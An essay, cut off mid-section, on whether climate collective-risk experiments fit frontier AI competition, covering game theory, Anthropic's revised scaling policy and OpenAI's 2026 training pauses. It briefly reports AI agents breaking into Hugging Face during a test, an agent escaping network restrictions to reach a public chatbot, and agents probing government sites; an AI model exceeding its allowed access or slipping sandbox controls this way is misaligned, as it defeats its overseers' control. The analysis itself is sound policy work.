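# How Frontier AI Competition Differs from Climate Collective-Risk Games

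## The climate experiments and what they found

In a collective-risk game, a group must jointly reach a target, or every member risks a large loss. Climate researchers have run these games in the laboratory since 2008, with real money at stake. Players can give up part of their money to keep the group from crossing a danger point (also called a "threshold"), which represents the level of emissions beyond which catastrophe becomes possible or certain. The best-known finding is that groups mostly cooperate when they know where the danger point is and mostly fail when they do not.

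Writers on artificial intelligence borrow these games because the two situations look alike. A handful of frontier developers, the companies or state projects able to build the most capable AI systems of their time, compete to make their systems more capable. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many researchers, including some at those companies, fear that people might lose control of a very capable system, or that someone might use one to kill on a huge scale. Either catastrophe would do harm far beyond the developer that built the system. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is an appeal to governments to hold all developers to "shared thresholds". Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, list AI with climate change and pandemics as a problem of this type. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in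 *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two AI firms that face a common disaster once capability gets ahead of safety. They take their cue from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in September 2026 called for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Pessimists also cite climate, and one quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* asks how the climate treaties have gone, adding that climate looks like a dramatically easier problem.

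All these comparisons assume that AI has a danger point, a level of capability beyond which catastrophe becomes possible or certain. People dispute this, but one can accept it for the sake of argument and ask whether the rest of the analogy holds.

### Two kinds of game

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A game may have several, and one can be terrible for every player.

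In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. In a coordination game, each player prefers to cooperate if the others do and to defect if they don't. The usual example is the "stag hunt", where hunters can bring down a stag only together.

A small change in how a nation ranks outcomes can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. The essay *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) ranks the outcomes of climate policy for a single nation from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). In the short run, a nation most prefers to pollute while others cut their emissions (4), then to cut along with them (3), then to pollute along with them (2), and least of all to cut alone (1). This is a prisoner's dilemma because the nation prefers to pollute whether others cut (4 to 3) or pollute (2 to 1). According to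 the essay, climate damage accumulates in the long run and the top two outcomes switch ranks. The nation then prefers to cut if others cut and to pollute if others pollute, which makes this a coordination game.

The change from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game matters a great deal for diplomacy. A promise to cut emissions means little in a prisoner's dilemma, since whoever makes it has a reason to break it, but in a coordination game others only have to believe it. Writers on AI disagree about which game applies to the AI race. The essay argues that the race stays a prisoner's dilemma for as long as the racers believe they can win, while *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the prisoner's-dilemma view in order to reject it. The climate experiments are useful here because they show, in euros, what turns one game into the other.

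### Six players and €120

Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the original experiment in 2008 as *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Students played in groups of six. Each began with €40 and, in each of ten rounds, paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common climate account. The group needed €120 by the end, an average of €2 per person per round, or half of the players' combined money. If the group reached the target, all six kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability they knew from the start, which was 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

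Ten groups played at each level of risk. Five reached the target at 90% risk, one at 50%, and none at 10%.

Expected payoffs explain most of these results. A player who pays the fair share in a successful group keeps €20. A player who pays nothing in a group that fails has a chance of keeping €40, which is worth €4 on average at a 90% risk of loss, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. So at 10%, the students who let the target go made the choice with the higher average payoff, for the group as well as for themselves. At 50%, the average payoffs are equal. Paying is clearly better only at 90%, and then only if the others pay too, because one person's €40 cannot fill a €120 account. The 90% version is therefore a coordination game, and half the groups failed to reach the target, most of them narrowly.

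Some players also noticed that they could rely on others to contribute more. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti repeated the design in 2023 with 540 students, using pounds and the 90% risk, and added smaller losses during the game for some groups. They afterwards sorted players into "fair players", who paid at least £20 over the game, and "extortioners", who paid less and left others to cover the gap. Covering the gap is sensible because a fair player who pays £24 instead of £20 to reach the target keeps £16 for certain, while one who stops at £20 and lets the group fail can expect to keep £2. Groups failed when they had too many extortioners for the fair players to make up the deficit.

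### Fifteen chips each

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how scientific uncertainty affects such a group. The two economists recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and had them play in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four versions of the game.

Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for a joint project. The first €1 bought up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each, which stand for ordinary emission cuts. The other €10 bought up to ten costly chips at €1 each, which stand for pulling carbon dioxide out of the air. Every chip, whoever bought it, paid €0.05 to each of the ten players; this is the benefit of slower warming, and it arrives whether or not the group avoids catastrophe. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Ten players can supply only 100 cheap chips between them,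 so reaching 150 takes fifty costly ones. (A separate €20 that nobody could spend made sure that no student ended up owing money.)

The players could also communicate in a limited way. Before choosing, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. Everyone saw all the proposals and pledges, and then all ten chose at once. After five practice rounds in shuffled groups, they played once for money.

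Suppose everyone gives 15 chips. Each player spends €1 on cheap chips and €5 on costly ones, keeps €5, receives 150 × €0.05 = €7.50, and ends with €12.50. A player who holds back one chip saves €1 but triggers the €15 loss for everyone in the group. A player who triggers the loss does best by giving nothing, which means keeping €11, receiving €6.75 from the other 135 chips, losing €15 and ending with €2.75. Giving a sixteenth chip costs €1 and returns €0.05. No player gains by changing their contribution alone, so everyone giving 15 is a Nash equilibrium.

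If nobody gives anything, each player keeps €11, loses €15 and ends €4 down. One player alone can add at most twenty chips, far short of 150, and even a cheap chip costs €0.10 and returns only €0.05 to its buyer. Nobody gains by giving alone, so everyone giving 0 is also an equilibrium, though it leaves each player €16.50 worse off than everyone giving 15. Whether a group ends at 15 or 0 depends on how confident each player is that the other nine will contribute.

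A known danger point makes cooperation an equilibrium only if the loss from catastrophe is large enough compared with what a defector saves. The €15 loss in this game is large enough. If the loss were X instead, a player who gave nothing while the others gave 15 would end with €17.75 − X, compared with €12.50 for also giving 15, so giving 15 is the better reply only if X is at least €5.25. With a smaller loss, players would free-ride even though they knew exactly where the danger point was. For losses between €2.50 and €5.25, they would do so even though the group would be better off avoiding the catastrophe.

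### Not knowing where, and not knowing how bad

In the impact-uncertainty version, the danger point stayed at 150 chips, but after everyone had chosen, a computerised spinning wheel picked a loss from €10 to €20, with every amount equally likely. In the threshold-uncertainty version, the loss stayed at €15 and the wheel picked a danger point from 100 to 200 chips. The fourth version made both changes.

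Uncertainty about the size of the loss should not affect cooperation. The average loss is still €15, and even the minimum of €10 is well above the €5.25 needed for cooperation. A player who withholds the 150th chip still triggers the full loss.

Threshold uncertainty removes that decisive chip. Between 100 and 200 chips, each additional chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. For each player, avoiding one percent of a €15 loss is worth €0.15. Adding the usual €0.05 per chip, a costly chip returns its buyer about €0.20 for €1, so a selfish player won't buy it, whatever the others do. The ten players together receive about €2 for the same €1, so the group would do best to buy all 200 chips. This conflict between individual and group interests makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

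Players then have no reason to contribute cheap chips either. Without costly chips, the group cannot contribute more than 100 chips, and contributions up to 100 do not change the odds of catastrophe. A cheap chip therefore returns only €0.05 for the €0.10 it costs, so the only remaining equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing.

The theory accurately predicted whether groups would succeed, but was less accurate about how much they would give. When both the danger point and the loss were known, eight of ten groups avoided catastrophe. In each of the two that failed, one student had pledged a normal amount and then given far less. When only the loss was uncertain, all ten groups succeeded. When the danger point was uncertain, all twenty groups suffered the catastrophe, whether the loss was known (ten groups) or uncertain (ten groups). Four of the twenty had given enough to reduce the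 chance of catastrophe to between 80% and 93%, but all four lost on the spin of the wheel. Groups gave an average of about 151 chips when both the danger point and the loss were known, and 77 when only the danger point was uncertain.

Contributions of 77 were well above zero but far short of what was needed. In the groups that knew the loss but not the danger point, 30% of students gave nothing and 36% gave exactly ten chips, all of their cheap ones. People gave a little when it cost them little, as they commonly do in laboratory versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

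When students knew the danger point, 98% gave at least what they had pledged. When they knew the loss but not the danger point, they proposed higher group targets (an average of 166, compared with 152) and pledged slightly more each, but 82% gave less than they had pledged. Many said afterwards that they had made their proposals and pledges to encourage others to give.

Later work has broadly kept the distinction between uncertainty about a threshold's location and uncertainty about its impact. Fernández Domingos and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about impact or timing helps cooperation in certain cases, while uncertainty about location generally hurts it. This distinction is easily lost when the findings are applied to AI. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the climate experiments to AI developers and claims that cooperative investment collapses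 when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain. In the 2012 experiment, uncertainty about the consequences did not reduce cooperation.

Mengesha's explanation of the collapse also differs from the one in the chip game. Mengesha argues that uncertainty makes each player doubt that the others will act. Such doubt can ruin a coordination game, but reassurance about the others would not have rescued the groups that failed in the chip game. Suppose a student faces a danger point somewhere between 100 and 200 and is sure that the other nine will give all twenty of their chips. Giving twenty as well leaves this student with €10. Giving only the ten cheap chips leaves €18 on average, after allowing for the 10% chance of catastrophe that this creates. If AI developers are in the same position, telling each other their plans will not be enough.

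### How much uncertainty cooperation survives

The range from 100 to 200 chips would have to shrink to about 15.8 chips wide for the group to have a coordination game again instead of a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger point is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range w chips wide, each extra chip within the range lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/w. That is worth €15/w to the person who buys it, plus the usual €0.05. Buying a chip at €1 is therefore worthwhile if 15/w + 0.05 is at least 1, which holds for w up to 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8.

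Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested the prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* by adding three narrower ranges to their earlier results, again with ten groups of ten students for each range.

| Danger point (chips) | Return to the buyer of a €1 chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average group contribution | Players who gave at least their pledge |
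|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, known | €15.05 if it is the 150th | 8 of 10 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain, the other 6 with a chance of 30% to 80% | 153.5 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 117.4 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 112.9 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 | 18% |

Cooperation stayed more or less intact when the target was uncertain by five chips either way, but collapsed when it was uncertain by ten, about 7% of the target. In the second case, where the target lay between 140 and 160, the most generous group contributed 139 chips, one below the bottom of the range. The theory predicted that behaviour would flip at a range of 15.8 chips. The results are consistent with that prediction, but they show only that the flip happens somewhere between a range of ten and a range of twenty.

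The widest range of uncertainty that still leaves a coordination game equals the loss divided by the net cost of a chip, so it grows with the stakes. People who apply this result to other fields tend to quote how narrow the range is and omit this dependence. If the loss were €95 instead of €15, the limit would be 100 chips, and even a danger point anywhere between 100 and 200 would leave a coordination game in which everyone giving twenty chips is an equilibrium. Barrett and Dannenberg kept the loss at €15 throughout, so how real players would behave at that limit is a guess. Still, "uncertainty about the danger point destroys cooperation" is too strong as a general law. It does so when the loss divided by the width of the uncertain range is less than the cost of one more unit of safety, and it is not obvious that this condition holds for a catastrophe as bad as the one people fear from AI.

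The price of contributing also matters when everyone knows where the danger point is. Half the groups in Milinski's game failed at a 90% risk, compared with two of twenty in Barrett and Dannenberg's game when the danger point was known. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute their groups' success to low costs and to communication, which Milinski's players did not have. Contributing fifteen chips cost a student €6 and returned €7.50 if everyone gave the same, not counting the benefit of avoiding catastrophe. Milinski's players gave up half their money and received only safety in return.

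A newer experiment partly separates the two explanations. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play online in groups of five over ten rounds, and every group could communicate through proposals and pledges. Each player held 40 tokens and lost 90% of what remained if the group missed its target. All groups with a known target of 100 tokens (half their money) reached it, but only 64% of those with a known target of 150 tokens (three-quarters of their money) did. So knowing the danger point and being able to talk about it do not guarantee success when avoiding the danger takes a large share of the group's money.

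Uncertainty did less damage in this experiment than in Magdeburg. When the danger point could be anywhere from 50 to 150 tokens, 80% of groups still reached 100, and when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, 28% reached 150. (Reaching the middle of the range doesn't guarantee safety, because the danger point drawn may be higher.) In the game with the lower range, total contributions barely differed between groups that knew the danger point and groups that did not. Hurlstone and colleagues think the most likely reason is that their range was narrower than in earlier repeated games of this sort. The players could also watch each other for ten rounds, whereas the Magdeburg students all chose once, at the same time. The total collapse of 2012 is probably an extreme case of the effect of uncertainty.

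Hurlstone and colleagues also tested warnings given halfway through a game. In an earlier experiment, a warning that removed 90% of the uncertainty more than doubled the chance of avoiding catastrophe, while one that removed 70% had no effect, much as we would expect from the dividing line. In the newer experiment, the warning also revealed that the danger point was closer than the players had thought. Players gave more after hearing it, but no more than 36% of groups reached the new target, which was not significantly better than the rate among groups that had faced the harder, uncertain target from the beginning.

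### From chips to other danger points

The instructions for the Magdeburg students described chips, accounts and a joint project, without using the word "climate". Barrett and Dannenberg concluded in 2012 that their results are "equally applicable to other situations" in which a group must act together to avoid a dangerous threshold. They discuss fish stocks at some length, and also mention space debris, which could make an orbit unusable, and antibiotic use that breeds resistant disease. They recommend trade restrictions and technology standards, remedies drawn from treaties on the ozone layer and on oil spills from tankers.

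Neutral wording shows that the result does not depend on students' feelings about the climate. It cannot show that some other problem has the payoffs of the chip game, and the remark holds only for problems that do. Writers on AI differ on how readily lessons from climate carry over. *Governing the Unprecedented*, an essay on what climate policy can teach AI safety, says that the intuitions of climate activists "map seamlessly" onto the governance of frontier AI. LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) were warier in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, an early use of the collective-risk game for AI. They note that it is "hardly obvious" that AI is similar enough to other social dilemmas for conclusions to transfer wholesale. Yet their model keeps nearly all of the climate game's structure. AI researchers pay a share of an endowment to follow ethical norms, and if too few of them pay, everyone runs the same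 risk of the same loss.

The results of the chip game would apply to AI only if AI competition shared five features of the game, or if any missing features made no difference.

- What cooperating consists of. The students cooperated by buying chips. AI developers would mostly cooperate by restraint, that is, by holding back capability that they could have built or used.
- Who gains from crossing the danger point. In the laboratory nobody did, and a shortfall cost all ten players the same €15. A developer that builds and uses a system beyond the danger point may expect a prize for being first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes countries that benefit when others restrict dangerous capabilities and would rather keep their own advantages.
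- Who the players are. Ten students held identical accounts, and none of them could reach the target alone. Frontier developers are fewer and unequal, and some answer to governments.
- What the players know. Every student knew the rules, everyone's payoffs and the exact odds on the wheel. A developer may not know how capable a rival's unreleased systems are, or what the rival believes about the danger.
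- What moves the danger point. In Magdeburg the wheel settled it, and no number of chips could shift it. Safety research might allow developers to go further before the danger begins.

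## Decide what cooperating consists of

For a frontier developer, restraint might mean not starting a training run or not releasing a finished model. Both are harder to rely on than a chip contributed in a climate collective-risk game.

In a climate collective-risk game, contributing a chip costs a player the same whatever the others do, and if one player gives too few, the others can give more. Nobody can take a chip back, and anyone can count the total at the end. Holding back AI capability differs in all these respects. The difference that weakens the analogy most is that nobody can make up for a developer that refuses to hold back.

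### Covering for a missing player

Suppose one of the ten students gives nothing, and the other nine know this in advance. They need to give 150 chips between them, or about 17 each. If six give 17 and three give 16, the group reaches its target and nobody exceeds the limit of 20.

Covering the gap is also worth it for each of the nine. A student who gives 17 chips pays €8, keeps €3, receives €7.50 from the project and ends with €10.50, which is €2 less than when all ten give 15. But a student who refuses to cover the gap does best by giving nothing. That student keeps €11, receives €6.65 from the remaining 133 chips, loses €15 and ends with €2.65. So this is another Nash equilibrium of the chip game, but an unfair one, since the student who gave nothing ends with €18.50. The group could still succeed with two such players if the other eight gave 18 or 19 each, but not with three, because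 seven players giving their maximum supply only 140 chips.

The Magdeburg students had little chance to make up for a shortfall, because they all chose at once and learned of a broken pledge too late. Milinski's players had ten rounds to notice a shortfall, and the fair players often covered for the extortioners.

Now suppose ten developers each choose how capable a system to build, on a scale from 0 to 20, and the danger begins above 5. If all ten stop at 5, everyone is safe. If one of them builds a system at 20, the other nine cannot offset it by going from 5 down to 0, because the system at 20 will still exist.

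The two games differ in one formula, the condition for catastrophe. Let *x*ᵢ be the amount player *i* keeps for itself, which is chips withheld in the climate game and capability built in the AI game. The students suffer the catastrophe if *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₁₀ exceeds 50, while the developers risk it if the largest of the ten numbers exceeds 5. Every student's restraint therefore counts equally, but whether the developers cross their threshold depends only on the least restrained of them.

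This overstates the case a little, because two dangerous systems are probably worse than one. If each carried an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, a second system would raise the total risk from 10% to 19%. A developer that abstains after a rival has crossed would therefore prevent an increase of nine percentage points, but it could not bring the risk below the 10% that its rival has already imposed.

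### Sums, weak links and best shots

Public goods are benefits that reach everyone, whoever paid for them. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) that the amount of some public goods depends on the smallest or the best single contribution. Economists had assumed that it depends on the sum of what people put in. He imagined a low, round island where each citizen builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest wall, so the smallest effort decides how safe the island is. When several batteries fire at one incoming missile, only the best shot matters.

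Scott Barrett, later one of the two economists behind the chip game, applied these categories to international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). He added mutual restraint, for problems that countries solve by agreeing not to do certain things.

| Kind of good | What decides the outcome | Example | Can the others cover for one that does nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | The total | Cutting emissions | Yes, up to the limit of what they can do |
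| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Eradicating smallpox | Only by going in and doing the work themselves |
| Best shot | The largest single effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Yes, one capable country is enough |
| Mutual restraint | Whether anyone does the forbidden thing | Not testing nuclear weapons | No |

In the chip game, players' contributions are added together, and the total must reach a threshold. Avoiding a dangerous AI system requires mutual restraint if the danger comes from the most capable system that anyone builds.

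Mutual restraint looks much like a weakest-link good such as smallpox eradication, since the least cooperative player decides the outcome in both cases. Smallpox could have survived in any country that failed to vaccinate, but foreign governments and the World Health Organization could send money, vaccine and staff to struggling countries. Nobody can abstain on another developer's behalf, so others can only persuade, pay or force it to abstain. The incentives also differ, because a developer that crosses alone may win a prize, while a country gained nothing by being the last to have smallpox.

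Weakest-link goods are hard to provide even without a prize. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil tested one in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), with groups of 14 to 16 students. Each student chose a number from 1 to 7. Everyone's pay rose by 20 cents for each step in the group's lowest number and fell by 10 cents for each step in their own. If all chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if all chose 1, each earned $0.70. Nobody could gain by choosing a lower number than everyone else, yet within a few rounds the lowest number in every group had dropped to 1. A single player choosing a low number was enough to make a high number a bad choice for the rest. These students could not talk to each other, as the Magdeburg students could, and their groups were larger than the number of frontier developers. Still, the result suggests that the chip game had eight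 successes out of ten partly because chips add up.

### A promise with conditions

A costly chip costs a player €1 regardless of what the other nine players contribute, whereas what a developer loses by holding back capability depends on its rivals. If every developer delays its next model by three months, customers have nowhere better to go, but a developer that delays alone may lose customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave.

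Anthropic changed its own rules for a related reason. From September 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, committed it to pause development and deployment if it reached the next level of capability before its safeguards were ready. It dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, took effect on July 8 and still includes the explanation. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

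Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had found its capability levels much more ambiguous than it expected, and in some cases could not tell whether a model had passed one. This ambiguity made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the stricter safeguards, such as security that could withstand the most capable state hackers, also looked impossible for one company to achieve.

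Anthropic's old promise was always conditional in principle, although many people read it as binding and Anthropic did not correct them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point to an escape clause. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the same capability thresholds without equivalent protections.

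An appendix to the new policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has sped up to roughly two years' worth in one year, probably because AI is doing the research.

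| Scenario | Condition | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model, or soon to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk for its own highly capable models, as far as it can judge, and to delay as needed until it does |
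| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a safeguard significantly better than its own, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost or effort | To make a significant effort to match or exceed that standard, though not necessarily to delay |

If a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic does not have the lead and not every competitor is safe, so neither of the first two commitments applies. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover, but it does not promise to. A single careless competitor is therefore enough to release Anthropic from its duty to wait, however many careful ones there are.

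This makes sense if restraint is a maximum problem, but would make little sense if it were a sum. In the chip game, a student who learns that someone else will give nothing should give 17 instead of 15. By contrast, a developer that learns a rival is about to cross has less reason to hold back, because it would gain much less from restraint and give up more.

If two equally matched, highly capable developers both adopted Anthropic's appendix, the result would depend on where they started. Each would have to keep up with the other if both could show that they had contained the risk, but neither would have to wait if neither could show this. Both outcomes are consistent with the policy, much as everyone giving 15 and everyone giving 0 were both equilibria in the Magdeburg experiment.

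Williams and Freund also notice a change in the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if others fell short. Now it begins with looser ones and tightens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might lead to much the same safeguards if Anthropic had perfect information, but it acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the evidence it needs to move away from its starting point. The new policy will therefore probably produce less restraint than the old one would have, if Anthropic had kept to it.

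Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause under the old rules, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company won't follow. They also say the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger a very costly pause. Their main concern is that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They add that a pause would have been a credible signal of serious danger, and that a published report admitting high risk will not have the same effect.

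### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI paused twice in 2026 without a promise from its rivals to do the same. The first pause followed an incident in July, when its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI had also stopped running its frontier models on its research computers for work that could execute code or reach the internet, and was letting jobs restart as they met new security rules. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

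The second pause followed a smaller incident on September 20, when an agent in training found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. According to a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, eleven days after the incident. The wider halt may have lasted about six days, since Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the decision to Friday, September 25.

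OpenAI has not said how much either pause cost. In August it mentioned only "great cost and delays to frontier research". The one figure it gave was for its new monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. That is the cost of a safeguard that continues after training resumes, rather than the cost of a pause. Like the price of a chip, it does not depend on what Anthropic or Google does. Nolan reports a similar expense at Anthropic, which moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Some safety work therefore looks like paying into a fund, but the fund covers only the developer that pays, since OpenAI's monitoring does not extend to anyone else's models.

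It is difficult to say how much OpenAI gave up without a price for the pauses. A student who gave fifteen chips gave up €6 out of €11, before counting the project's returns. OpenAI lost some weeks on some of its work, while ChatGPT and its public service for software developers kept running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper. Both pauses also followed failures at OpenAI, while lawmakers were pressing the industry to slow down, so a company that cared only about its own liability might have done the same. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a week or two on its own, but they are little evidence of whether it would stop for a year for everyone's benefit.

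They also show how easily a developer can undo its restraint. Milinski's players never got their money back, even if the group failed. OpenAI lost time, and the Beijing newspaper reports that it would start a new run instead of restarting the one that had reached the chatbot. But it kept its staff, computers and methods, and could still build whatever it had planned. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in late September OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". That model already existed, so OpenAI could have undone its restraint on any later day just by deciding to release it.

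This partly helps cooperation, because a developer can try a pause, see whether the others join in, and stop if they don't, having lost only a few weeks. A student who gave fifteen chips to a group that failed could not get them back. But past restraint gives developers no lasting protection, whereas a group of students is safe for good once 150 chips are in the account. Ten developers that have all abstained for a year must abstain again the next year, and the effort fails if any one of them crosses the line even once.

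Outsiders also find restraint hard to see. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but didn't announce it until October 23, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for three weeks anyone relying on public statements would have thought the pause was still on. A few days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Around the start of September, Nolan reports, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. An observer in mid-August would have counted one developer holding back, when there were or would soon be two.

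Even when a company announces a pause, outsiders can't tell whether it stopped training to protect the public or because something broke. OpenAI's pauses were a bit of both. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, welcomed them but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, which is roughly a request for restraint that can be measured.

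### Emission cuts are restraint too

A climate researcher could fairly object that cooperating in real climate policy also means holding back. A country cuts its emissions by not burning coal it could have burned, and gives up the cheap power. If so, much of the contrast so far is between AI and a laboratory game rather than real climate policy.

I think the objection is right about most of the contrast. A steelmaker that pays a carbon tax at home can lose orders to a foreign competitor that doesn't, so the cost of cutting emissions also depends on what rivals do. Coal left in the ground this year can be burned next year. Emissions are easier to observe than training runs, since fuel sales leave records and power stations are hard to hide, but that is a difference of degree.

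Countries can cover for one another because warming depends on total emissions. If one country emits a hundred million tonnes more than its share, the rest can emit a hundred million less or remove the same amount of carbon dioxide from the air, which is what the costly chips represented. This would be expensive and unfair, and it would fail if the holdout were as big as the largest emitters, but it is physically possible to cover for most countries. Developers have no equivalent way to make up for another developer that builds a dangerous system.

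One climate problem does have the same structure as AI's. A single country could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, probably quite cheaply, and everyone would live with the side effects. Other countries could not offset this through their own restraint. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the "free-driver" problem, because the country that wants the most cooling sets the temperature for everyone. This problem may be a better starting point than emissions for drawing climate lessons about AI.

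Some dangers of AI, however, do add up. The chance that somebody uses a model to help make a weapon presumably grows with the number of poorly guarded models and the number of people who can access them. Each developer's care reduces the total risk of that kind, whatever the others do, so the chip game is a better guide there. The maximum matters most for the danger that people might lose control of one very capable system.

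### Giving and taking in the laboratory

An economist can turn the chip game into a game of restraint without changing any payoffs. All 200 chips start in the project, and each student can take out up to twenty. The first ten chips are worth €1 each to the student who takes them and the next ten €0.10 each, and every chip taken costs each of the ten students €0.05. If the group takes more than 50, everyone loses €15. Taking five chips in this game is the same as giving fifteen in the original. Restraint alone makes no difference to the theory, because the equilibria are the same and so is the group's ability to cover for a greedy member.

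Describing cooperation as providing a benefit or as avoiding a harm seems to make some difference to people. In *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle*, James Andreoni (1995) had students divide tokens between themselves and their group. He told some that investing in the group would benefit the others, and the rest that investing in themselves would harm the others, though the payoffs were identical. Students who heard about the benefit put about 34% of their tokens into the group, and those who heard about the harm put in about 16%. *Public Good Provision and Public Bad Prevention* (Sonnemans, Schram and Offerman, 1998) compared providing a public good with preventing a public bad in a game with a threshold. Groups cooperated less when the task was prevention, and the gap grew as they repeated the game.

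*Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons* (Gächter, Kölle and Quercia, 2017) comes closest to the case of AI. Some players could contribute to a common project, while others started with everything already in it and could withdraw. Cooperation broke down more often among those who could withdraw. They were less inclined to match others' cooperation, though more willing to punish those who took too much. This is discouraging for Anthropic's second commitment, which is a promise to match others' cooperation. The result may not carry over, because a company that has written its conditions into a policy is less likely than a student to respond to how the choice is described.

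Barrett and Dannenberg's finding about uncertain danger points also has a counterpart in experiments on restraint. In *Resource Dilemmas with Environmental Uncertainty and Asymmetric Players* (Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman, 1990), each member of a group requested a share of a common pool without knowing its exact size. If the total requested exceeded the pool, nobody got anything. The less certain players were about the pool's size, the more they requested.

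## Set the payoff for crossing first

Nobody in the Magdeburg experiment could gain anything by taking the group past the danger point, but an AI developer that crosses it might. The winner's prize is the commercial, military or political advantage for whoever crosses first and keeps control of the system. If the prize is large enough, the coordination game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma, even if everyone knows exactly where the danger point is.

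### A prize in the climate game

Suppose a climate game has two players. Holding back costs a player 6, and if either crosses, both lose 15. These are the amounts from Magdeburg, leaving out the small return that each chip paid.

Each player ends with −6 if both hold back and −15 if both cross. If only one crosses, that player ends with −15 and the other with −21, because the other also gave up 6 trying to prevent the catastrophe. Each player's best reply is to do what the other does (−6 against −15 if the other holds back, −15 against −21 if the other crosses), so this is a coordination game.

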